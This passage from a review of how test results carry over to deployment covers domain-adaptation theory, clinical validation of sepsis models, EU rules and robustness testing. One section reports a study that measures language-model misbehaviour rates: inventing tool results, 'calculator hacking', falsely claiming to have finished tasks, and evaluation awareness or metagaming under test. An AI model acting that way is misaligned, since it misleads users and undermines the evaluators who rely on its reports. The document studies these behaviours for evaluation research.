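Unlabelled target data look the same in both rows, so they cannot show whether weighting will fix the classifier or ruin it. As described, only the first row is a covariate shift. The proof removes this difference by giving source and target different points above 0.9, interleaved like odd and even numbers. Both rows are then covariate shifts with small λ, and the learner still cannot tell them apart.

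These are worst-case results. Every method does badly on some target, but that target may be unlike anything in practice, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that adaptation often works. The theorems also no longer apply once the learner has labelled target examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the total number of examples required grows without bound as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which provably help.

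The theorems support the critics' reply. Without some assumption about how two distributions are related, no method can show that a result from one holds on the other, so it is unreasonable to demand a test that can. Koh and colleagues built WILDS on the same understanding, that models "cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts".

### A strong and a weak reading

How well the reply answers the argument depends on how strongly the argument is read. On a strong reading, tests on distributions other than the target are worthless, which is false. Such tests can refute general claims, expose causes of failure and, when the domains are a random sample, estimate the probability of failure in the next one. On the same reading, a held-out test at hospital 1 would be worthless as evidence about next year's patients there, since it too assumes that those patients will be similar.

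On a weak reading, the argument is that every claim based on a test must state its target and the assumption that connects the test to that target. The impossibility theorems support this reading by showing that such claims always rely on an assumption, stated or not. Santos-Grueiro similarly concludes that safety tests for language models remain informative but support narrower claims than developers often draw from them.

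Stating the assumptions can change a conclusion considerably, even though the weak reading may sound like something everybody already accepts. One example is the conclusion drawn from the 70.3% accuracy of standard training at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital.

| Target of the claim | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|
| The test patches from the fifth hospital's ten slides | The labels are correct |
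| Next year's slides at the fifth hospital | The ten slides are typical, tumours are as common as in the test, and staining and patients stay the same |
| Dutch hospitals in general | In addition, the fifth hospital is typical, although the researchers chose it for looking unusual |
| Hospitals in other countries | In addition, slides and patients there resemble Dutch ones |

The assumption about how common tumours are is certainly false in ordinary use. Koh and colleagues balanced the data so that half the patches contain tumour, but in real slides the two classes are usually very unequal. Suppose 2% of the hospital's patches contain tumour, and the model classifies 70% of each class correctly. Out of 10,000 patches, it correctly flags 140 of the 200 with tumour and wrongly flags 2,940 of the 9,800 without. Its accuracy is still 70%, but fewer than one in twenty of the patches it flags contain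 tumour.

This example also shows that matching the inputs is not enough to support a claim that a model is useful. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that some robustness tests address whether the test data is valid but keep other assumptions, such as that all errors are equally bad. A model that misses a pedestrian on the pavement can have the same accuracy on perfectly matched data as one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road.

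Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, apply the same standard to data from systems already in use. They argue that any claim about a system should include its operating conditions from the start. Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged. Because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions, a low rate could mean a better system or easier roads. A study of Waymo's cars had a firmer basis because it compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Its conclusions still apply only to the conditions that the comparison matched.

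Lin, Guo and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which sets the terms of a comparison before anyone interprets the data. It specifies the ability in question, the outcome that stands for it, the number of opportunities for that outcome, the conditions of use, how the data arose, and the system or group used for comparison. The contract lets a reader see where two distributions differ, although it cannot make them match.

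Making narrower claims takes more data, because each claim needs its own test cases. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed for systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. Suppose a developer wants to certify that at least 90% of a system's answers are correct, the true figure is 95%, and the accepted risk of a false certificate is 5%. For an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate, the developer needs 179 answered test cases. To certify fifty groups separately, such as fifty hospitals, with the same overall risk, the developer needs 450 cases for each, or 22,500 in all. If the true figure is 91%, each group needs 13,407. The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the developer fixed before drawing the test cases, so a hospital that later changes its scanner may have to repeat the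 certification.

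## Sampling the deployment itself

If a test result carries over only to data like the test data, developers can try to take the test data from the deployment itself. Some deployments are impossible to sample in advance, but hospitals keep records of past patients and AI companies keep records of past conversations, and both have begun using these records as test data.

### The Epic sepsis model

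Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The American company Epic sells electronic health record software that includes a model to warn staff which patients are at risk. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Epic first sold one version of the model to all hospitals and reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Later studies elsewhere found AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64; random guessing would score 0.5.

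*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and reported 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between the results, and the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that range may come from differences in method, because a study can score every prediction the model makes or only the highest one for each patient.

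Epic has since announced that it will fit the model to each site's patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. That is a large improvement, but performance still varied between institutions and most alerts were false alarms, so the study advises hospitals to run their own tests.

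### Recurring local validation

Youssef and colleagues think hospitals should stop treating external validation as the decisive test. Many medical models use what the paper calls operational inputs, which describe how a hospital works rather than the patient's body. If doctors who suspect sepsis order a certain blood test, for example, the order itself predicts sepsis, but only where doctors have that habit. The scanner mark at hospital 1 worked the same way. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a readmission model that did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those cities.

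They propose *recurring local validation*, which borrows from the way software companies maintain their models:

1. The hospital tests the model on its own past records.
2. It runs the model in *silent mode*. The model makes predictions about current patients, staff do not see them, and the hospital later compares them with what happened.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the data from the silent period.
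4. It repeats the test regularly for as long as the model is in use.

Silent mode can reveal problems that are hard to see in past records. For example, a record may contain a blood result that staff entered hours after the model would have needed it. The trial can also be short. Youssef and colleagues cite a study that adapted a general model of patient deterioration to COVID-19 with a small amount of data from the first weeks of the pandemic.

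The repeated tests can take months. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases. Measuring that figure to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 cases. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year, 5% of them with sepsis, needs about nine months to collect that many. A new scanner or a change in staff habits could do harm for much of that time before the test detects it.

Once staff can see the model's alerts, successful treatment also distorts the tests. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the model flags 60 of them. If treatment then prevents sepsis in 20 of the 60, the records show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its measured hit rate falls from 60% to 50%, and the 20 patients who avoided sepsis count as false alarms. Retraining the model on these records would train it to ignore some of the signs that staff had acted on. Silent mode avoids this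 problem because nobody acts on the predictions, but for the same reason it cannot be used to measure what happens when staff do act on them.

### The case for keeping external validation

In *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023) argue that external validation should use only new data from the population the model is meant for. They find results from other populations too hard to interpret. They also prefer that an independent team do the testing.

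Their example is a score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. German researchers developed it on a registry in which 43.8% of patients' hearts restarted. In an Asian study the figure was 8.2%, and the score's baseline needed adjusting. Two European studies had rates closer to the German one, 44% and 50%, yet found that the predicted probabilities were inaccurate for some groups of patients, while a study with a rate of 28% found them accurate. A population that resembles the target on an obvious measure, such as this rate, may therefore still be a poor stand-in for it.

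Both proposals call for data from the place of use. They differ mainly over who should do the testing. The history of the Epic model supports using independent teams, because outside researchers discovered the gap and published it. A hospital that checks only its own installation protects its own patients, but it doesn't warn anyone else and can't learn how much performance varies between hospitals, which the next buyer would like to know. The range of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 comes from testing at several institutions at once. A hospital can use external validation to decide whether a model deserves a local trial, then use the trial to decide whether to switch it on.

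### The European Union's data requirement

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to match their data to the intended use. Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as that purpose requires. Developers' data practices must cover their assumptions about what the data represent and any gaps that would prevent compliance.

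These duties do not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 42* adds a presumption that a system meets the rule about settings if its developers trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting of use. Neither article explains how large a setting is or how to measure whether data reflect it. For a sepsis model on sale across the EU, the setting could be a single hospital or all 27 countries. The Epic results suggest that a model could meet the rule for the EU as a whole and still fail in many hospitals.

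### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The developer of a chatbot has a convenient sample of what users will ask the next model, namely what they asked the last one. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method based on this idea, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The researchers draw recent ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying details, cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
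2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. **Forecast.** Another language model grades every reply for a fixed list of misbehaviours, such as hateful content or invented search results. The share of replies with each fault is the forecast for the new model.
5. **Check.** After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

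The last step makes the central assumption of this approach testable. It is also unusual, because developers rarely publish a figure that their own later data can contradict. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last of these, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

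| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts the model's reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

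In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something.

### How good the forecasts were

Developers most want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from an older OpenAI test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), close to the 50% expected from guessing.

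The comparison is a little unfair to the older test, which used difficult prompts. Three of its six misses concern extremist content, where those prompts produced no failures in any model and so gave no prediction. When the older test did predict a direction, it was right in 7 of 10 cases. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. The simulation still looks better, but by less than in the headline figures.

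A stricter baseline assumes that nothing changes, so that GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Williams and colleagues had said in advance that they would test whether their forecasts beat this baseline. The forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average error was not lower (p = 0.66), because large misses on false facts and calculator hacking outweighed a large success on tool results.

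Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer than an assumption of no change in 8. This is weak evidence for the forecast, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and developers learn which categories those are only after release. The simulation adds to last period's rates a warning of which rates may change. Its warning about tool results was correct and valuable, but its warning about false facts had the direction wrong.

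The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, whose real rate was 21 times the predicted one. To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own deployment. This gives a third rate, which splits the error into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{real rate}}{\text{rate on GPT-5.4's conversations}}}_{\text{environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{rate on GPT-5.4's conversations}}{\text{forecast}}}_{\text{prompts}}$$

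The environment factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversation in real use and in the simulation. It differs from 1 if, for example, the simulated browser behaves differently from the real one. The prompts factor compares conversations from before and after the release, using the same model and simulation for both.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between their software for generating replies and the software in real use.

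This finding suggests that matching a test set's conversations to those in the target deployment is not enough. The conversations matched fairly well, but the forecast failed because the system around the model was different. The prompts were also easy to match, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released within a few months of each other. Even so, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but it suggests that developers should sample the most recent conversations they have.

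### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer can sample its users' conversations. OpenAI's sample leaves out business customers, programmers who use its models through their own software, conversations with attached files and people who do not allow the company to use their data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outside researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's creators gathered the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish.

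Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used the rates of 19 misbehaviours in those replies to predict the rates in deployment. The predictions were within a factor of 11 of the deployment rate 95% of the time. That is imprecise, but the rates range over a factor of about 10,000, so WildChat can still be used to separate common problems from rare ones. GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, also showed it on WildChat at a rate similar to that in deployment, although the conversations are years older than the behaviour.

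WildChat is less useful for comparing models. In the analysis by Williams and colleagues, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

Results were weakest for the six misbehaviours most connected with agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. These misbehaviours include falsely claiming to have finished a task and inventing tool results. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, probably because WildChat contains hardly any agent tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

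Sheahan and Carroll needed OpenAI's private data to measure these errors. An outside group that used WildChat on another company's model would not know how far off its figures were. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI companies check public collections against their own records and publish the result. Outsiders would then know how the two distributions relate without seeing any private conversations.

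### Evaluation awareness

Real conversations also have the advantage over invented test questions that they don't look like a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results misleading if the model then behaves better. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will check or score the answer.

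| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests range from mathematics and programming problems to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. The separate copy seems to have recognised them mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". These cues serve the same role as the guardrails in Santos-Grueiro's grid world, and a sample of real conversations mostly lacks them from the start.

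The difference from traditional tests is good evidence that sampling real use removes the most obvious cues, but the figures do not prove that a model can't tell a simulation from real use. A detector could label 5% of both as tests because both contain some homework questions, and still miss a detail that occurs only in the simulation. Ruling that out would require having the detector compare real and simulated conversations directly. The two measures based on reasoning also depend on the model writing down what it notices. These doubts hardly affect the difference from traditional tests because it is so large.

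### Tools and scaffolds

Simulation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and servers that have changed since the task was first run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave this simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. Then they showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation of each task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator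 had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is the direct comparison missing for the chat data, and the result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The tasks all belonged to the developer's own staff, the researchers had the complete code for each one, and they had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this kind of judge. Outside developers who build products on OpenAI's models use tools and code that OpenAI cannot copy.

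These developers also write their own *scaffolds*, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and turns its text into actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a change of scaffold is itself a distribution shift. A model answering a short question about a moral dilemma receives a tidy description and a few options. An agent in the same situation would receive a stream of emails, chat messages and files, would have to notice the dilemma for itself, and could act in many small steps.

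Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when running as agents. In another experiment, 13.6% of an OpenAI model's solutions to engineering problems beat the median human, and a better scaffold raised that share to 59.1%. They call the evidence preliminary, and much of it concerns older models, but it is enough to show that a model's safety score in one scaffold need not hold in another.

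Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the point as a formula:

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

The behaviour *B* of a system in use depends on the model *M*, the scaffold *S* and the context *C*, which includes its users and the supervision they receive. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. The second clinic's system may be much safer, but testing the model alone cannot reveal the difference.

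Testing models and scaffolds separately is not enough either, because a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four scaffolds on three leading models and graded 180 transcripts for how well each system helped users to check its answers. One scaffold, whose instructions explicitly called for this help, raised one model to the highest possible score and had no measurable effect on another. With an average of 15 transcripts per combination, the experiment could detect only large differences, but this difference was as large as the scale allowed. A developer who wants to know how a product behaves therefore has to test its model and scaffold together, and test again after changing either.

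### New uses and users who react

The simulation replays what people asked the previous model. If the new model can do something its predecessor could not, such as manage a bank account, the old conversations contain no requests for it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide no evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do. Developers often release a new model because of such jumps, so the forecasts are weakest for the new abilities, which developers know least about.

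The simulation also stops after one reply, so it misses how users react to that reply. If the new model refuses a request that the old one would have granted, some users will give up and others will rephrase it until they succeed. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so the omission seems to matter little for the average rate of common faults. It could matter much more for the few users who deliberately look for ways around the model's rules, because they will adapt to the new model's weaknesses, which nobody could have exploited in the old conversations.

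### How rare a behaviour a sample can reveal

Even a perfect sample of a deployment shows only what happens often enough to appear in it. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 samples. A behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would occur three times on average in that many samples, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. That chance falls quickly for rarer behaviours.

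| True rate | Expected number in 100,000 replies | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

A sample must contain about 3/*p* replies to have a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs with probability *p* per reply. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies, that is 30 million replies. A service that produced 100 million replies a day would produce that failure ten times a day on average, while a simulation of a million replies would have a 90% chance of missing it.

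A behaviour can also appear in a sample without being recognised. If a grader wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten false alarms, among which the three real cases are easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. With that assumption and a stricter limit on the chance of a miss, they needed about 700,000 conversations to reach the same threshold of 0.003%. They found no new kind of misbehaviour above that threshold in GPT-5.4.

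A threshold of 0.003% is low enough for everyday faults such as false claims about tools, but far too high for a failure that would be catastrophic even once, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records. Developers could sample more heavily from risky conversations and correct for this with importance weighting. That helps only if they know which conversations are risky and already have some in their records. Otherwise they have to search for the inputs that cause the failure.

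## Tests that use no sample from the target

Evaluators sometimes can't sample from the target, for example because a hospital hasn't opened yet or because old conversations don't contain forms of misuse that nobody has invented. They can instead calculate how badly a model would do if their existing data changed in specified ways, write tests from a description of correct behaviour, or search for inputs on which the model fails. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing sample.

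### The worst part of an existing dataset

In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) look for the part of an existing dataset on which a model does worst. The evaluator chooses which variables must keep the same distribution, which variables' distributions may change, and how large the part should be.

Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on 1,000 patients. One of the model's inputs is whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test.

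| Patients | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, test ordered | 160 | 10% |
| Sepsis, no test | 40 | 50% |
| No sepsis, test ordered | 80 | 30% |
| No sepsis, no test | 720 | 5% |

The model makes 96 errors, an error rate of 9.6%. Doctors elsewhere may order the test more or less often, so the evaluator keeps the share of patients with sepsis at 20% and lets test ordering change. The worst half of the data must therefore contain 100 patients with sepsis and 400 without. Those with sepsis are all 40 untested patients and 60 tested ones, with 26 expected errors. Those without sepsis are all 80 tested patients and 320 untested ones, with 40 expected errors. That makes 66 expected errors in 500 patients, or 13.2%.

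| Part of the data | Tested, with sepsis | Tested, without sepsis | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 80% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Worst 50% | 60% | 20% | 13.2% |
| Worst 20% | 0% | 50% | 24.0% |
| Worst 10% | 0% | 100% | 34.0% |

In general, let *W* be the variables that may change, *Z* the fixed ones, μ(*W*, *Z*) the expected error for patients with given values of both, and *s* the chosen share of the data. The worst-case error is

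$$R_s = \max_h \; \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\mid Z\big] = s$$

The function *h* gives the fraction of each group that goes into the selected part. It depends only on *W* and *Z*, so it cannot select individual errors. If it could, the worst 9.6% of the data would consist of the model's 96 errors, and every imperfect model would have a worst-case error of 100% for some size of the selected part.

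The worst-half error rate of 13.2% is an upper limit for any change in doctors' habits that makes no decision more than twice as common among patients with the same diagnosis. This assumes that the error rates within the four groups stay the same. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), which considers all subpopulations of a given size, also estimates a "certificate of robustness", the smallest size at which performance is still acceptable. If the hospital can tolerate an error rate of 15%, that size is 40% in this example, which allows any decision to become up to 2.5 times as common.

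Real patients differ in too many ways for a table of four groups, so Subbaswamy and colleagues train a second model to estimate μ. The estimate becomes less precise as the selected part gets smaller. The second model may also underestimate the error in a small group where errors are common, which makes the worst case look better than it is.

The researchers tried the method on a real sepsis model, using 10,000 held-out emergency patients from one hospital. Doctors there ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients, while doctors at a second hospital in the same network ordered it for 23%. The worst 39% of the first hospital's data also had a testing rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on that part was roughly its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The match is encouraging, but the researchers needed the second hospital's testing rate to choose the 39%. Its closeness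 is also partly luck, because the two hospitals had similar patients and a worst-case estimate guarantees only a lower limit on accuracy.

The analysis was also useful without data from the second hospital. In the smaller subsets of the data where the model did worse, the link between having sepsis and getting the test was weaker. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model will do worse at hospitals that test patients widely than at those that test selectively, which a regulator could put on a warning label.

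### Bounded changes to a named mechanism

The last rows of the table describe a hospital where doctors test half or all of the healthy patients and none of the sick ones. No real hospital works like that. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give a similar example and argue that it is often hard to know which size of subpopulation is plausible. They ask the evaluator to describe the change itself. For test ordering, they add a number δ to the log-odds of a test:

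$$P_\delta(\text{test}\mid \text{patient}) = \sigma\big(\eta(\text{patient}) + \delta\big)$$

Here η is the log-odds in the existing data, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The evaluator sets a limit on δ, and the method finds the worst change within that limit.

Suppose the odds that a patient is tested can at most double or halve. If they change by the same factor for everyone, the model's error rate is highest when they double. The share tested then rises from 80% to 89% among patients with sepsis and from 10% to 18% among the rest, and the error rate rises from 9.6% to 10.5%. If the odds can change separately for the two groups, the error rate is highest, at 12.3%, when they halve for patients with sepsis and double for everyone else. The evaluator can therefore decide whether doctors at another hospital might be less selective about whom they test, or might only test more or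 less often overall.

Several mechanisms can change at once. Thams and colleagues experimented with computer-generated faces, letting 31 probabilities change, such as the chance that an older woman is bald or that a younger one wears lipstick. They approximated the effect of small changes with a quadratic function, then searched for the changes that would most reduce the accuracy of a classifier that distinguished men from women. Average accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4%, and it fell by 23% when the limit on the size of the changes was four times as large. In 96 of 100 runs, a search based on importance weighting found less harmful changes. It also predicted an accuracy of 82.1% for changes under which the classifier was 88.9% accurate, probably because it favoured changes for which it underestimated accuracy.

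The results depend on whether the evaluator named the right mechanisms, measured the relevant variables and set a sensible limit. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case result can create false confidence if the specified changes leave out important real ones.

### Why reweighting cannot reach new inputs

Both methods change how often existing kinds of case occur. If 1% of a hospital's patients are over 90, the methods can simulate a hospital where the share is 10%. But like importance weighting, they cannot add a kind of case that the data lack, such as children at a hospital that has never treated any. Thams and colleagues prove that their shifted distributions always have the same support as the original data. Subbaswamy and colleagues similarly point out that data from an emergency department cannot be used to reliably assess intensive care, because some events occur only in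 intensive care.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) encountered this limit in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* when they tried to explain a model's fall in accuracy. The model, which predicted whether people had a job, was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. To test whether the relation between people's characteristics and employment had changed, they could compare only the kinds of people found in both states. Measuring the part of the fall due to people who were rare or absent in West Virginia requires labelled data from Maryland.

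Some worst-case methods create new inputs. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) combines changes in subpopulations with corrupted data and finds the disturbance needed to push a model's error to a set threshold. Someone still has to determine the correct answer for each corrupted input. Adding noise to an adult's blood pressure reading may not change the correct answer, but it does not produce a child's record.

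### Tests written from a description of correct behaviour

People often know what a system should do with an input that is missing from their data. "I didn't love the food" is a complaint, whether or not it occurs in any dataset. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned such knowledge into a method called CheckList. The tester lists the capabilities a task requires, such as understanding negation or ignoring typing errors, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

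- A *minimum functionality test* consists of simple examples with known answers. A template that combines different negations, positive verbs and things to review can produce hundreds of sentences like the one about the food.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether the tweet counts as positive.
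- A *directional expectation test* makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive.

Only the first kind of test needs known correct answers. The others compare a model's answers before and after a change to the text, so testers can use unlabelled text. Testers still have to trust the rule behind the test, which can have exceptions. For example, replacing a beach resort with a war zone could reasonably change the tone of a tweet.

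In 2019 the researchers tried CheckList on commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The three systems failed 90% to 100% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Google's system changed its answer in 20.8% of cases when only the location changed. These systems are long out of date, and the paper's two user studies are more informative about the method. In one, Microsoft's team found many previously unknown faults in its product in a session of about five hours, although it had already tested the product extensively. In the other, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions.

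| Help given | Tests written | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 6.2 |

Each group had only six people, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from the list, which reminded people to test things they would otherwise have overlooked.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) start from existing test examples instead. Experts change each example slightly, usually in a way that changes the correct answer. One original example pairs two pictures with the true statement that one of them shows two chow dogs facing each other. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the statement false. A model that relied on a habit of the dataset's writers will tend to give the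 old answer.

The researchers made such *contrast sets* for ten datasets. In the table, consistency is the share of sets in which a model answered the original and all its edited versions correctly.

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about pairs of pictures | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Questions involving numbers in a text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
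| Positions for and against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

The edited examples were not simply harder, since people scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, though they lost 6.8 points on one of the other three tasks with a human comparison. The model's fall in accuracy from 76.4% to 61.1% on the picture task is better evidence that it relied on shortcuts than the consistency figures, which look worse than they are. Each set for that task has about two edited versions, so a model with these accuracies and independent errors would get everything right in only about 27% of sets.

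Gardner, Basmova and colleagues state that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows the model gets something wrong near a particular example, but a pass can't show that it gets everything right, because nobody can write every possible edit. The edits also stay close to the original dataset, so a contrast set made from film reviews provides little evidence about how the model handles tweets.

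Evaluators now use similar methods on language models. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) gave professional exams to 60 language models and retested the best ones with metamorphically transformed questions. Metamorphic testing is the software technique behind CheckList's invariance and directional tests. It helps show whether a high score depends on a question's exact form, which matters when a model may have seen the original in training. *RefineBench* (2025) graded individual answers from 34 models against checklists, and under its strict measure an answer passes only if it meets every item. Both results depend on someone having thought of the right requirements beforehand.

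### Searching a large pool of images

A search can find faults that nobody thought to write down. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, which divides this search between a person and several models. The person enters a topic, such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching pictures from five billion web images. The person marks some of the tested model's answers as right or wrong. The tool then looks for pictures that resemble the failures, while a language model suggests new topics.

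Forty people with training in machine learning each tested strong image models with AdaVision and with a simpler version that only searched for the topic they typed. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of them found at least two separate faults with it, compared with one person using the simpler version. Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and an image classifier labeled a kitchen counter as a microwave.

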